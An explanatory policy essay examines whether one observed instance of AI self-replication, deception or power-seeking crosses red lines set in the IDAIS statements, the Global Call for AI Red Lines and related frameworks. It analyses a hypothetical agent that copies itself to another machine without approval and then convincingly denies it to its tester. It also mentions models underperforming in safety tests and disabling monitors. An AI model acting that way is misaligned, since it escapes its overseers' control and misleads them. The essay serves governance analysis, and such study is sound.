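# Does one observed instance cross an AI red line? Self-replication, deception and power-seeking in international statements and developers' safety frameworks

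## What a red line must specify before one event can cross it

In AI governance, a red line is a limit on what an AI system may do, or what people may use it for, that its proposers believe nobody should ever cross. Scientists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed red lines against AI systems copying themselves without approval, deceiving their overseers, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction or breaking into computers.

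No definition of "red line" is universally accepted, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviors too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". The survey gave its 166 experts a different definition, in which a red line is a threshold set by unacceptable capabilities, whatever safeguards the developer adds. A behavior is something a system does, while a capability is something it could do, so a single event bears on each differently.

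Most of the proposals appear in three groups of documents. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have issued joint statements, one of which is a list of red lines. IDAIS is a series of meetings of leading AI scientists that Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell began in October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The Global Call is an appeal that civil-society groups launched in September 2025 for governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Frontier safety frameworks are the policies that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish on severe risks from their most capable models.

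### Limits on people and limits on systems

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by nine members of its council on the future of AI, including Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviors. Limits on use apply to people, as when the EU's AI Act restricts how they may use AI-based video surveillance, while behavioral red lines apply to the system itself, whatever its user wants. In the council members' example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, even if spying would help it fulfil a legitimate request.

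Governments usually enforce limits on human conduct by punishing violations afterwards, but the council members expect behavioral red lines to be enforced through both design requirements before release and penalties after a breach. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, goes further and puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show in advance that a system will stay within the line. It compares this approach to the treatment of nuclear plants and aircraft.

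A behavioral red line is worded as an absolute prohibition, like a criminal law, but it applies to a machine, whose reliability people normally express as a rate. A person who commits one burglary has broken the law, however rarely they do it, whereas engineers state how often a part may fail.

### What a system can do, tends to do and did

Capability means what a system can do when it tries or when someone makes it try. Propensity means how likely it is to do something under given conditions. Behavior here means what it did on a particular occasion.

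The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act, lists capabilities separately from propensities, which it describes as "inclinations or tendencies". Self-replication, in which a system makes a working copy of itself, is listed as a capability and power-seeking as a propensity. Deception is on both lists, since a model may be able to deceive without being inclined to. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit combined the two categories when they referred to a system's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", with autonomous replication as one of the means, in a passage reproduced in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025).

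Small changes of wording turn one concern about self-replication into three different rules:

- An AI system must not be able to copy itself without human approval.
- An AI system must not tend to copy itself without human approval.
- An AI system must not copy itself without human approval.

A system breaks the rule on ability if testers show that it has the skill and the access to make an unapproved copy, even if it has never made one in ordinary use. Access matters as much as skill, because the same model may be able to copy itself on an open network but not inside a locked test environment. The rule on tendency requires a pattern, and a system that copies itself once in a million sessions hardly "tends" to. Only the rule on the act is worded so that a single event is enough to break it. A system that makes an unapproved copy was able to do so at least once and in those conditions, so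 a breach of the rule on the act is normally evidence of a breach of the rule on ability, but not vice versa.

Published proposals use more than one of these forms. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses "be able to" for replication, and the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* write of systems "capable of replicating". The World Economic Forum council members write that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Russell co-founded IDAIS, signed the Call and contributed to the Forum's article, which suggests the differences in wording may not reflect considered disagreement. The OECD site's post mixes forms within a single list of behavioral examples: developers must make systems that are unable to conduct public surveillance, refuse requests for help with bioweapons, and never pose as human. These three requirements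 differ on whether one lapse is enough to cross the line.

### One copy in 1,000 runs

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with software tools. Suppose a tester runs an agent 1,000 times. It does nothing wrong in 999 runs, but in the other it copies itself to another machine without approval. Did the agent cross the red line on self-replication?

The answer depends on five questions, which apply equally to every proposal:

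1. What does the text prohibit: an ability, an act or an outcome?
2. How many occurrences, or how high a rate, does it take to cross the line?
3. Do events in tests count, or only events in ordinary use?
4. Who decides that a system has crossed the line?
5. What follows if it has?

Besides an ability or an act, a red line can specify an outcome. The IDAIS line on cyberattacks, for example, concerns attacks that result in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", so a harmless intrusion would fall outside it. Even a rule against the act of replication leaves room for dispute about what counts as a copy. The researchers in the 2025 replication experiments required a separate, running copy with the same functionality, made without human help. The IDAIS scientists also count the creation of a new system of similar or greater ability. If the agent in the test case moved its weights (the numbers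 that make up a trained model) to the other machine but never started them, it made no copy in the experimenters' sense. The AI Office uses a separate term, self-exfiltration, for such a transfer out of secure storage.

Replication is still one of the easier behaviors to define, because it consists of identifiable actions. The OECD site's post contrasts it with power-seeking. An agent that acquires more computing power to finish an assigned job faster has gained resources, but it is hard to say when the gain becomes undue. The post's tentative definition is an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but "substantially" itself needs defining. As a general remedy, the post proposes marking out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case.

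Most of the wording does not specify how many times a behavior must occur, and the exceptions suggest that once is not enough. The AI Office defines deception as behavior that "systematically" produces false beliefs, which a single false statement would not satisfy. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) reports that systems built on two language models replicated themselves in more than half of the trials, and concludes that they had passed the line. The IDAIS wording does not set the limit at half. If the line concerns ability, one clean success might have supported the same conclusion, but if it concerns propensity, a success rate in trials of replication skill does not show whether the systems crossed it.

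Campaigners for red lines also use rates when they discuss engineering. *AI red lines*, a research agenda from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helps to run the Global Call, cites the civil aviation standard of about one catastrophic system failure in a billion flight hours and proposes a standard at least as strict for existential risk. That threshold is very strict, but it is still a rate rather than a rule that one event is enough. A rate also depends on the conditions under which it is measured. The OECD site's post calls statistical error bounds insufficient because attackers deliberately search for the rare input that makes a system misbehave. If a system fails on one in 1,000 ordinary tasks, someone who knows which task caused the failure may be able to reproduce it at will.

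Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, objects that developers now set red lines on specific prompts, outputs and harms. The working paper instead proposes numerical thresholds on how a model ranks values, kinds of evidence and sources of information. Instances would no longer be counted, and a model copying itself once would matter as a possible symptom of a faulty ranking. None of the three main families of documents has adopted the proposal.

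A red line must specify whether it covers elicited behavior, which is behavior that appears in a test designed to bring it out. Companies that sign the AI Office's Code promise to use strong elicitation and to give their evaluators versions of a model with the fewest safeguards. If such a version copies itself, that is good evidence of ability but much weaker evidence of how the released product will behave. The World Economic Forum council members make a similar distinction when they link to violations that "have already occurred" or that tests have shown to be feasible. Treating every test event as a violation would fall hardest on the developers who test most rigorously, but ignoring tests would mean waiting for an escape in the real world, which defeats the purpose of a preventive limit.

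Someone must then establish that the event happened and that it falls under the rule. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their highest average rating, 1.56, went to the statement that outside parties should be able to verify thresholds. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) as judges of whether a system had exceeded a threshold. One reason for this preference, according to the CeSIA agenda, is that without measurable definitions a company can reinterpret its own rule to let the next model through. In the test case, the developer might attribute the copy to a misconfigured test environment, and an auditor with the same logs might disagree.

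The table applies six possible rules to the one copy. All six are illustrations and none is a quotation.

| Rule | Has the agent crossed the line? |
|---|---|
| No system may be able to copy itself without approval. | Yes, if the copy works and one success is enough to show ability. |
| No system may copy itself without approval in more than 1 in 100 test runs. | No. The observed rate is 1 in 1,000. |
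| No system may copy itself without approval, in tests or in use. | Yes. |
| No system in public use may copy itself without approval. | No. The copy happened in a test. |
| No system may cause serious harm by copying itself. | No, unless harm followed. |
| No system may copy itself without approval, as an accredited auditor determines. | Not until the auditor has ruled. |

Making a red line this precise can cause it to miss dangerous behavior. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which AI researchers disagreed about whether red lines work as governance. Even supporters doubted that anyone could measure a threshold as abstract as "autonomous self-improvement". One participant complained that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk that prompted it. A former researcher at a leading AI company called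 red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both remarks apply to the table's rule with a limit of 1 in 100, which is the easiest to check but would pass an agent that escapes once in every 200 runs.

### Crossing a line and triggering a consequence

The fifth question differs from the other four because it concerns what someone must do after an event, not whether the event counts as a violation. A text can define one unapproved copy as a violation without obliging the developer to shut the system down, or require the shutdown without defining the copy as a violation.

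The IDAIS scientists published their list of red lines and the consequence for crossing them in separate statements. In their 2023 statement from Oxford, which appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, they recommended defining red lines that, if crossed, "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all copies. That passage does not specify the lines. The Beijing statement of March 2024 lists them but attaches no consequence to the particular system that crosses one.

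Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company whose system crosses a red line should notify its board (1.38), an independent public body (1.35) and the government (1.26), and that it should pause development and deployment until the system is back within the line (1.27). However, the questionnaire defined red lines by capability, so the answers do not show that respondents would want a pause after one act. The World Economic Forum council members mention fines, liability and automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation as possible measures, but they do not set a fixed response for any of their lines. The *AI red lines* agenda, published in November 2025, two months after the Call, still lists "What should key actors do if an AI red line is crossed?" among its research questions.

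A text can also attach a consequence to an event without setting a red line. For example, a duty to report a serious incident may apply after one event, before anyone has decided whether the system exceeded a limit. Such a duty is a single-instance trigger, meaning a rule under which one confirmed occurrence is enough to bring about a stated consequence. A prohibition with no stated consequence is not a single-instance trigger, however absolute its wording. Under such a prohibition, the developer in the test case could concede that the agent had crossed the line and still start run 1,001.

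## What the IDAIS statements say, clause by clause

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety have issued joint statements from five meetings: Oxford (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice (September 2024), Shanghai (July 2025) and London (April 2026). Neither the Oxford rule on termination nor the Beijing list of red lines alone calls for a developer to shut down an agent that has copied itself once, so whether the statements call for this depends largely on whether the two should be read together.

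The Safe AI Forum organizes the meetings. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 19 signatories for Oxford and 24 for Beijing, with 11 people on both lists. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, signed in Beijing alongside governance specialists and a few company leaders, including the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. The signatories sign as individuals, so the statements do not commit their governments or employers. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to them, which does not mean that the officials adopted them.

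AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has English copies of the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements but warns that it may have left out footnotes. Tsinghua University has published the London text in English and Chinese. For Shanghai, the organizers and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the statement, have each published an account. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London texts don't specify how many times a system must do something to cross a line, so whether one instance is enough has to be inferred from their verbs and adverbs.

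### Oxford, 2023: termination without a list

The termination clause in IDAIS (2023) is one sentence in a paragraph about national regulation. The signatories recommend "clear red lines" and immediate termination of any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. They also ask governments to maintain the ability to carry this out. They do not specify what the red lines are. Elsewhere, IDAIS (2023) warns of misinformation, weapons of mass destruction and systems that escape human control, but it does not mention self-replication, power-seeking or deception of overseers.

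The duty to terminate arises if a system crosses a line. In ordinary English, stepping over a line once counts as crossing it, so the natural reading is that one crossing is enough. But that depends on how somebody later defines each line. The clause would allow a line at the first unapproved copy, or one at "more than one unapproved copy per 100 runs". Under the second definition, an agent could make ten unapproved copies in 1,000 runs without anyone having to terminate it.

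The Chinese version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published beside the English, is slightly firmer. A separate sentence requires the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies once the system crosses the red line, but does not name who must shut them down. The Chinese word for "once", *yidan* (一旦), means "as soon as", not "one time", so the sentence does not specify how many instances it takes to cross the line. It does rule out waiting after a crossing to see whether the behavior recurs.

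The termination clause covers only copies of a model, while the neighboring proposal on registration would cover "open-source copies and derivatives". If a developer had trained a second model from the first, the clause would apparently not require terminating the second, even though it might have inherited the behavior.

Under the statement, developers of the most advanced models should show regulators, during training as well as before release, that their systems will not cross the lines. In the accompanying press release, Stuart Russell said of developers who could not demonstrate safety that "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Since developers would have to make their case during training, an event in a laboratory test would presumably count against them. The statement states no role for regulators after a crossing and does not specify who would decide that one had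 occurred, although termination depends on that decision.

In the paragraph on research, the Oxford signatories write that advanced systems must be robust against "rare failure modes". An agent that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has such a failure mode. This is the closest the signatories come to discussing single events, and it suggests that they did not regard rarity as an excuse. But they list robustness as a goal for future research and do not call for terminating systems that lack it.

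### Beijing, 2024: five lines in different grammar

The Beijing list has five entries, each with a word or phrase that narrows it. IDAIS describes the list as non-exhaustive and promises to build on it at later dialogues.

| Red line | What a system should not do or be able to do | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself | "without explicit human approval and assistance" |
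| Power-seeking | Take actions to increase its power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "substantially", for the help with design |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously | "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to make its designers or regulators misjudge whether it will cross the other lines | "consistently" |

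The replication clause applies to a system's ability to copy itself, so an actual copy is evidence of a breach that began earlier. The system's good behavior on every other occasion is no defense, because it does not remove the ability. Even a spotless record would not prove compliance, since a system may be able to copy itself without ever having done so.

The words "able to" are an awkward match for "approval", because permission does not change what a system can do. The clause makes most sense if the model needs something outside itself to make a copy, such as a password that only a person has. A developer could then comply either by building a model too weak to copy itself or by confining a stronger one. The clause also requires "assistance", so on a strict reading, a system that could copy itself unaided after a person had approved would still cross the line.

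Under the power-seeking clause, no system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The clause restricts actions, so an agent that could seize control of a data center complies as long as it does not try. Although "actions" is plural, a single action could breach the clause, just as a rule against bringing weapons into a courtroom covers one knife. Whether it does depends on "unduly", which could refer to the size of the increase or to whether the system was entitled to it. An agent that rents one extra server for an hour has probably not gained enough to matter on the first reading, but on the second it breaches the clause if nobody allowed the rental.

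The word "to" is also ambiguous, since it could introduce either the purpose of the action or its result. An agent that tries to give itself an administrator's privileges and fails has acted with the prohibited purpose but gained nothing.

The deception clause has the most conditions. A system crosses the line if it can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four. This excludes lies to customers, lies to designers about other subjects, and lies that nobody believes. The clause does not mention intent. If a model performs worse in safety tests than it could, and its developer underrates it as a result, the model has caused a relevant misunderstanding whatever the reason for its performance.

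The word "consistently" appears to mean that a single lie does not cross the line. One successful lie shows that a system can mislead its designers, but the clause concerns whether it can do so reliably, and testers would normally need repeated trials to find out. Without the word, any model that had ever given its developer a convincing but mistaken account of its own abilities would be over the line. Someone who wanted a stricter rule could answer that one deception may last a long time, since a model might hide an ability throughout six months of testing with a single false answer. That reading stretches the sentence, because "consistently" describes how the system causes misunderstandings, not how long they last.

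The same clause casts some doubt on the literal reading of the replication line, because it refers to a system's "likelihood or capability to cross" the other lines. If the replication line prohibits an ability, the "capability to cross" it would be a capability to have a capability, which hardly makes sense. The phrase makes sense if a system crosses the line by doing something on a particular occasion. The signatories may have thought of unapproved copying as an ability when they wrote one clause and as an act when they wrote the other.

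According to the IDAIS organizers' summary, which differs again, the scientists want to prohibit the development of systems that "can autonomously replicate, improve, seek power or deceive their creators". This version turns power-seeking into an ability and drops "unduly" and "consistently". By the summary's wording, though not the statement's, one successful lie to a developer would show that a system is over the line. The statement's wording is more authoritative because the signatories endorsed it. Still, they met for only two days, and it would be unwise to assume they carefully negotiated every adverb.

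The signatories did not consider the list ready for use. They write that "comprehensive methods and techniques to operationalize these red lines" should exist before there is a meaningful risk that one will be crossed. Operationalizing a line means making it something testers can measure. Until somebody does that for "unduly", two honest evaluators can disagree about the same action.

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". Their examples of a convincing demonstration are rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs. One unapproved copy refutes a proof that a system cannot copy itself, but one copy in 1,000 runs does not refute a guarantee that the system will copy itself less than once in 500 runs. Whether a system that copies itself once fails an empirical evaluation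 depends on the pass mark. By accepting all three kinds of evidence, the signatories left room for a tolerated rate, although "will not be crossed" sounds absolute.

The enforcement proposed in the Beijing statement applies to countries. National regulators would adopt requirements that match a global standard, an international audit would check those requirements, and access to global markets would depend on the result. The aim is to prevent both "development and deployment" of systems that breach the lines, so a breach inside a laboratory counts as well as one in public use. However, auditing a country's regulations is a slow way to respond to a single agent that crosses a line.

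### Venice, 2024: a warning before the line

In Venice, the scientists kept the Beijing list and added an earlier boundary. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) requires developers to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement", and adds that this will take further scientific consensus on risks and red lines. So six months after Beijing, the signatories still regarded the lines as unfinished, and they did not define "unduly" or "consistently" in the new statement.

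The new boundary is the early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". A model below the threshold needs only limited testing. Before releasing a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use. The signatories want the argument to be quantitative and strong enough to convince the scientific community. States could also forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved it.

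The definitions of these thresholds do not include how often a model misbehaves. If a model copied itself once in a test, that could show it has the relevant ability, and the developer would then face closer examination and perhaps a delay. The developer would still have to make a safety case after many clean tests, because the signatories say that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model" and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe.

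The statement mentions "tripwires" twice, both times in lists of emergency measures that also include model registration and disclosure. A literal tripwire goes off the first time it is touched, so the word suggests that one instance would be enough. But the signatories do not specify what would set a tripwire off or what would happen next. They might have meant an escape from a test environment, or only a high score on a test of dangerous skills.

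They are more specific about shutdown, and suggest "safely shutting down a model if operated in an out-of-scope environment" as one automated check that could run while a model is in use. A single departure from that scope is enough to trigger the check, but the trigger depends on where the model is running, not on how it behaves. If a safety case covered only office work and a hospital installed the model to advise on treatment, the check should shut the model down, but it would not shut down a model that deceived its developer in an approved office.

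The Venice signatories do not set the level of any threshold in this scheme, say how confident a "high-confidence" safety case must be, or explain how to draw the boundary of an approved environment.

### Shanghai, 2025: actions that AI must never take

By the fourth meeting, the scientists were describing systems that already existed. They emphasized in their statement that some of these show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. "Propensity" is a strong word, because a single incident could hardly establish one. The organizers report that the statement supports the claim with several examples and case studies.

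The claim almost implies that some systems have crossed the Beijing line on deception, but a system can undermine its creators' controls, for example by disabling a monitor, without consistently misleading them about the other red lines. Even so, 12 people signed both statements, and under the Oxford approach, terminating those systems would have been an obvious proposal. The scientists instead called for safety assurance from developers, global red lines and research into AI that is safe by design. Neither the organizers nor Concordia AI reports a call to shut anything down.

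The proposed red lines also changed in form. Beijing's replication clause prohibited an ability, but the organizers describe the new proposals as "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for "actions AI must never take", and Concordia AI describes them as behavioral. If the signatories meant "never" literally, no rate of such actions is acceptable, and one confirmed action crosses the line. However, the phrase comes from the organizers' own summary, and their summary of the Beijing statement dropped two important qualifiers. The wording is therefore reasonable evidence that the scientists had moved toward prohibiting acts, but weak evidence that they had decided a single act would count.

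The desire for verification may explain the change. An inspector with complete logs can confirm that a system made a copy or, with more effort, that it did not, but no finite number of tests can confirm that a system is unable to make one. Deception is harder to verify, whether as an act or as an ability, because a system that deceives its overseers may also leave them with misleading records. The organizers mention an international body to coordinate standards and verification, and that body would have to settle such problems.

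At a conference in Shanghai a few days after the meeting, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the hosts, released a framework that builds on the Venice idea of two boundaries by using both red lines and early-warning indicators. It covers self-replication and strategic deception, among other risks, and a companion report evaluates 18 models against the indicators and red lines.

### London, 2026: delayed release and no red lines

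The London declaration does not mention red lines, self-replication, power-seeking or deception. Its full English text appears in Tsinghua University's news report on the meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title refers to preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks. The signatories focus on how criminals, terrorists and lone individuals could use AI in cyberattacks and biology. They mention loss of control over AI systems once, near the end, among "the broader set of risks ahead".

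The declaration says governments and developers should agree on "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and should write them into a legal compact so that compliance is not voluntary. The delay need not be permanent. It gives evaluators time to assess the model and defenders time to fix vulnerabilities, and it matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall weights after release. As in the Venice statement, the trigger is a level of capability, and it applies before the public can use the model.

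The Beijing list said that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems can execute offensive operations "that once required weeks of specialist labour". They did not claim that these systems had crossed the Beijing line, and perhaps the systems had not, since the London declaration is mainly about people who use AI to attack, while the Beijing clause is about attacks that a system carries out by itself. But the ability is close to the one that the scientists had wanted to prohibit, and they responded by recommending identity checks, early access for defenders and delayed release.

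In both Shanghai and London, the scientists saw systems at or near one of their own lines and asked for stronger safeguards rather than termination. They may never have meant the Oxford termination rule to apply to the Beijing list. Or they may still have favored termination but seen little point in requesting it from governments that had no legal power to order it. The second explanation is weaker for London, where the signatories were willing to ask for a new legal compact and could have included a power of termination in it.

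### The one copy under each statement

The table applies the statements to the test case of one unapproved copy in 1,000 runs.

| Statement | Has the agent crossed a red line? | What should follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | The statement draws no lines. | Termination of the system and all its copies, if someone has drawn a line that covers the event. |
| Beijing, 2024 | Yes for replication; possibly for power-seeking; no for deception. | Nothing specific to this agent, though its developer can hardly show that it will not cross the line. |
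| Venice, 2024 | The same as Beijing, whose lines it adopts as examples. | A full safety case before release, and shutdown of a copy that runs outside its approved environment. |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Yes, if unapproved copying is one of the actions that AI must never take. | Neither published account describes a consequence for the agent. |
| London, 2026 | The declaration contains no red lines. | Testing and delayed release, if the agent's hacking ability exceeds a cyber threshold. |

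The Beijing replication clause requires explicit human approval as well as assistance, and the agent had no approval. This makes the developer's best defense, that a person helped, a poor one. The developer might call it assistance if the tester had left the password to the other machine where the agent could find it, but that would not be explicit approval. The copy may also count as power-seeking, since the agent gained the use of a second machine. One machine is a small gain, but the agent had no right to it, so whether this counts depends on how an evaluator interprets "unduly".

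Suppose the tester then asks the agent whether it made a copy, and the agent convincingly denies it. The agent has now misled an overseer about crossing a red line, but the deception clause covers this only if it happens "consistently". The Beijing statement would therefore treat the copy as proof of a breach but would not count the single lie about it as a breach, even though the lie might be more alarming.

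The Venice shutdown rule produces an equally odd result. An automatic check should stop the copy, because it is running on a machine that no safety case covers, while the original agent continues to run in its approved environment. But if the agent copied the model without the monitoring software, nothing on the second machine would enforce the rule.

A single-instance rule is clearest when the Oxford and Beijing statements are read together. Beijing prohibits the ability to copy without approval, one working copy proves that ability, and Oxford requires immediate termination of a system that crosses a red line. Eleven people signed both statements, so combining them is plausible. But Beijing neither repeats nor mentions the termination clause, and Oxford applies termination to "clear" red lines. Beijing does not describe its own lines that way, and they still needed operationalizing. The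 combined rule would also reach far beyond misbehavior, because it would require terminating every system that testers had shown to be capable of unapproved copying, including one that had copied itself only because an experimenter told it to.

Even a developer who accepted the combined rule would not know how much to shut down. "An AI system" could mean the agent in the test, in which case the developer would delete that agent and its one copy. It could also mean the underlying model. "All copies" would then include every copy in commercial use, and one event in a laboratory would require the developer to withdraw the product from all customers.

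## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and what governments had agreed by late 2026

The IDAIS scientists left it to governments to turn red lines into rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines set governments a deadline of the end of 2026. With about five weeks left, leaders had endorsed common testing, shutdown mechanisms and better sharing of information about incidents. But the declaration that nine governments signed in Paris on 9 November does not prohibit any AI behavior or specify how many occurrences would require anyone to act.

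### The text that people signed

The campaign began on 22 September 2025, just before world leaders met at the UN General Assembly. InfoCom's *Παγκόσμια συμμαχία απαιτεί δεσμευτικά όρια για την αποτροπή κινδύνων από την ΤΝ* (2025) names three coordinators: the French group CeSIA, the AI governance group The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, and more than 300 had signed by July 2026. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and a principal scientist at Google DeepMind.

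The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is four short paragraphs long. The last asks for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the deadline. The document neither defines a red line nor gives an example of one. It comes closest to setting a standard when it calls for all providers of advanced AI to be "accountable to shared thresholds", but a threshold could be anything from a first occurrence to a test score. It also says that some systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior". It gives this as a reason to negotiate and does not ask anyone to withdraw those systems.

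CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, explained the campaign in two ways that point toward different rules. holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes him as saying that the goal is to prevent large and possibly irreversible risks "before they happen", which calls for a limit on what AI is able to do. It also quotes him as saying that nations must at least agree on "what AI must never do", which describes a limit on its actions.

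### The organizers' examples

Everything more specific comes from the FAQ that the organizers publish below the Call. They caution that their answers "may not capture every signatory's individual views". They also write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and they leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Signing the Call is therefore not evidence that a signatory accepts any of the examples. The organizers have revised the FAQ since the launch, and this section discusses the wording as of 30 July 2026.

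The phrase "under any circumstances" in the FAQ's definition of a red line rules out exceptions but leaves open what counts as a breach, so it does not by itself mean zero tolerance. A country can ban drunk driving under any circumstances and still set the blood alcohol limit above zero. Similarly, governments could refuse every exception to a ban on self-replicating AI, including for commercial value or military need, and still disagree about how many copies show that a system belongs in the banned category.

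The organizers divide their examples into limits on uses and limits on behaviors, and they explain behaviors as "what the AI systems can do". That is a description of ability. The four examples under this heading fit it, because each would prohibit something that a developer does:

- releasing, without controls, agents that are capable of disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- deploying systems that help people to develop weapons of mass destruction, or that violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
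- developing or deploying systems that are "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization"
- developing systems that nobody can immediately terminate after losing meaningful control of them

A developer breaches the replication rule by developing even one prohibited system. An actual copy is only evidence of that breach, as it is under the Beijing clause.

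The organizers credit the replication example to Chinese and American scientists, but its wording differs from the Beijing clause. It is looser in one respect, because it requires human authorization but not human assistance. The word "significantly" seems to apply to improvement, not replication, so a developer could not defend a copy by arguing that it was small.

This rule would be awkward to apply during development, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after at least part of its training. By the time a test reveals that a model can replicate itself, the developer has already developed a system with that ability. The organizers do not explain in the FAQ whether a developer that then deletes the model or removes the ability has complied with the rule, or has broken it and made amends.

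The fourth example, which the organizers call the termination principle, is the closest thing in the FAQ to a rule that a single instance could trigger. The organizers state it in two ways. In the list of examples, it is a design requirement that developers must not build a system people cannot stop. Later, the organizers trace the principle to the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI and describe it as "an obligation to shut down any AI system" over which people can no longer ensure meaningful control. A developer with a working off switch meets the design requirement even if it never uses the switch, whereas the obligation requires a shutdown after one loss of control. Someone would still have to decide what counts as losing control. If an agent copies itself to a machine that its tester can wipe within a minute, the tester could reasonably claim to have been in control throughout.

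Neither deception of overseers nor power-seeking is among the behavior examples. The closest entry to deception is human impersonation, which the organizers classify as a use. It covers systems that make users believe they are talking to a person, so a system that misled its own developer about its abilities would not breach it. The omission is surprising because the organizers cite "systems showing deceptive behavior" elsewhere in the FAQ as a reason for urgency. They may have left it out because they wanted examples that could "command broad international consensus". Governments can more easily agree to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, the first example in the list, than on when an AI system has gained undue influence.

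One event could hardly satisfy the wording of several entries. The organizers' cyber example covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles", which a single exploited flaw would not show. Their persuasion example requires abilities that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and use on large populations. The entry on children is stricter. It would prohibit using AI to generate child sexual abuse material and sets no minimum quantity, so one image would breach it. But the organizers list this too as a limit on use, so it sets no precedent for how to count actions a system takes on its own.

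The entries on children and persuasion appear to be additions, since InfoCom's report on the launch covers the other examples in some detail but mentions neither. The report describes the cyber example only in general terms, without the passage on patching. Its summary of the replication example already refers to systems capable of replicating without explicit human approval, so the organizers seem to have kept the capability test unchanged while they expanded the rest of the list.

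### From examples to something an inspector could check

In the six months after the launch, the organizers held six workshops in five countries. One was at the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, which met in London with 76 experts from 16 countries. According to the organizers, participants at every workshop independently identified the same six areas of concern: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children.

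This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the same campaign convened the workshops and had already published examples in most of these areas. A shared list of areas also leaves the difficult choices open. Unapproved copying, deception of overseers and power-seeking could all come under "loss of control". Two governments can agree on that heading while one wants to prohibit the first unapproved copy and the other only systems that can spread across the internet.

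The organizers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty with a list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose "severe penalties for violations". A technical body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would write standard protocols for the audits and verify compliance.

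Those protocols would probably settle how many instances it takes to cross a line. Before an auditor can declare a system capable of replicating, someone must decide which tools the system gets, how well secured the other machines are and how many attempts it may make. If a protocol allowed ten attempts, an agent that copies itself in one run out of 1,000 would pass the test about 99% of the time. Even if the treaty prohibited replication absolutely, technical staff could set a tolerance in an annex that few diplomats would read. The organizers see the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a starting point, but add that governments would need to harmonize and strengthen the companies' definitions of critical capabilities.

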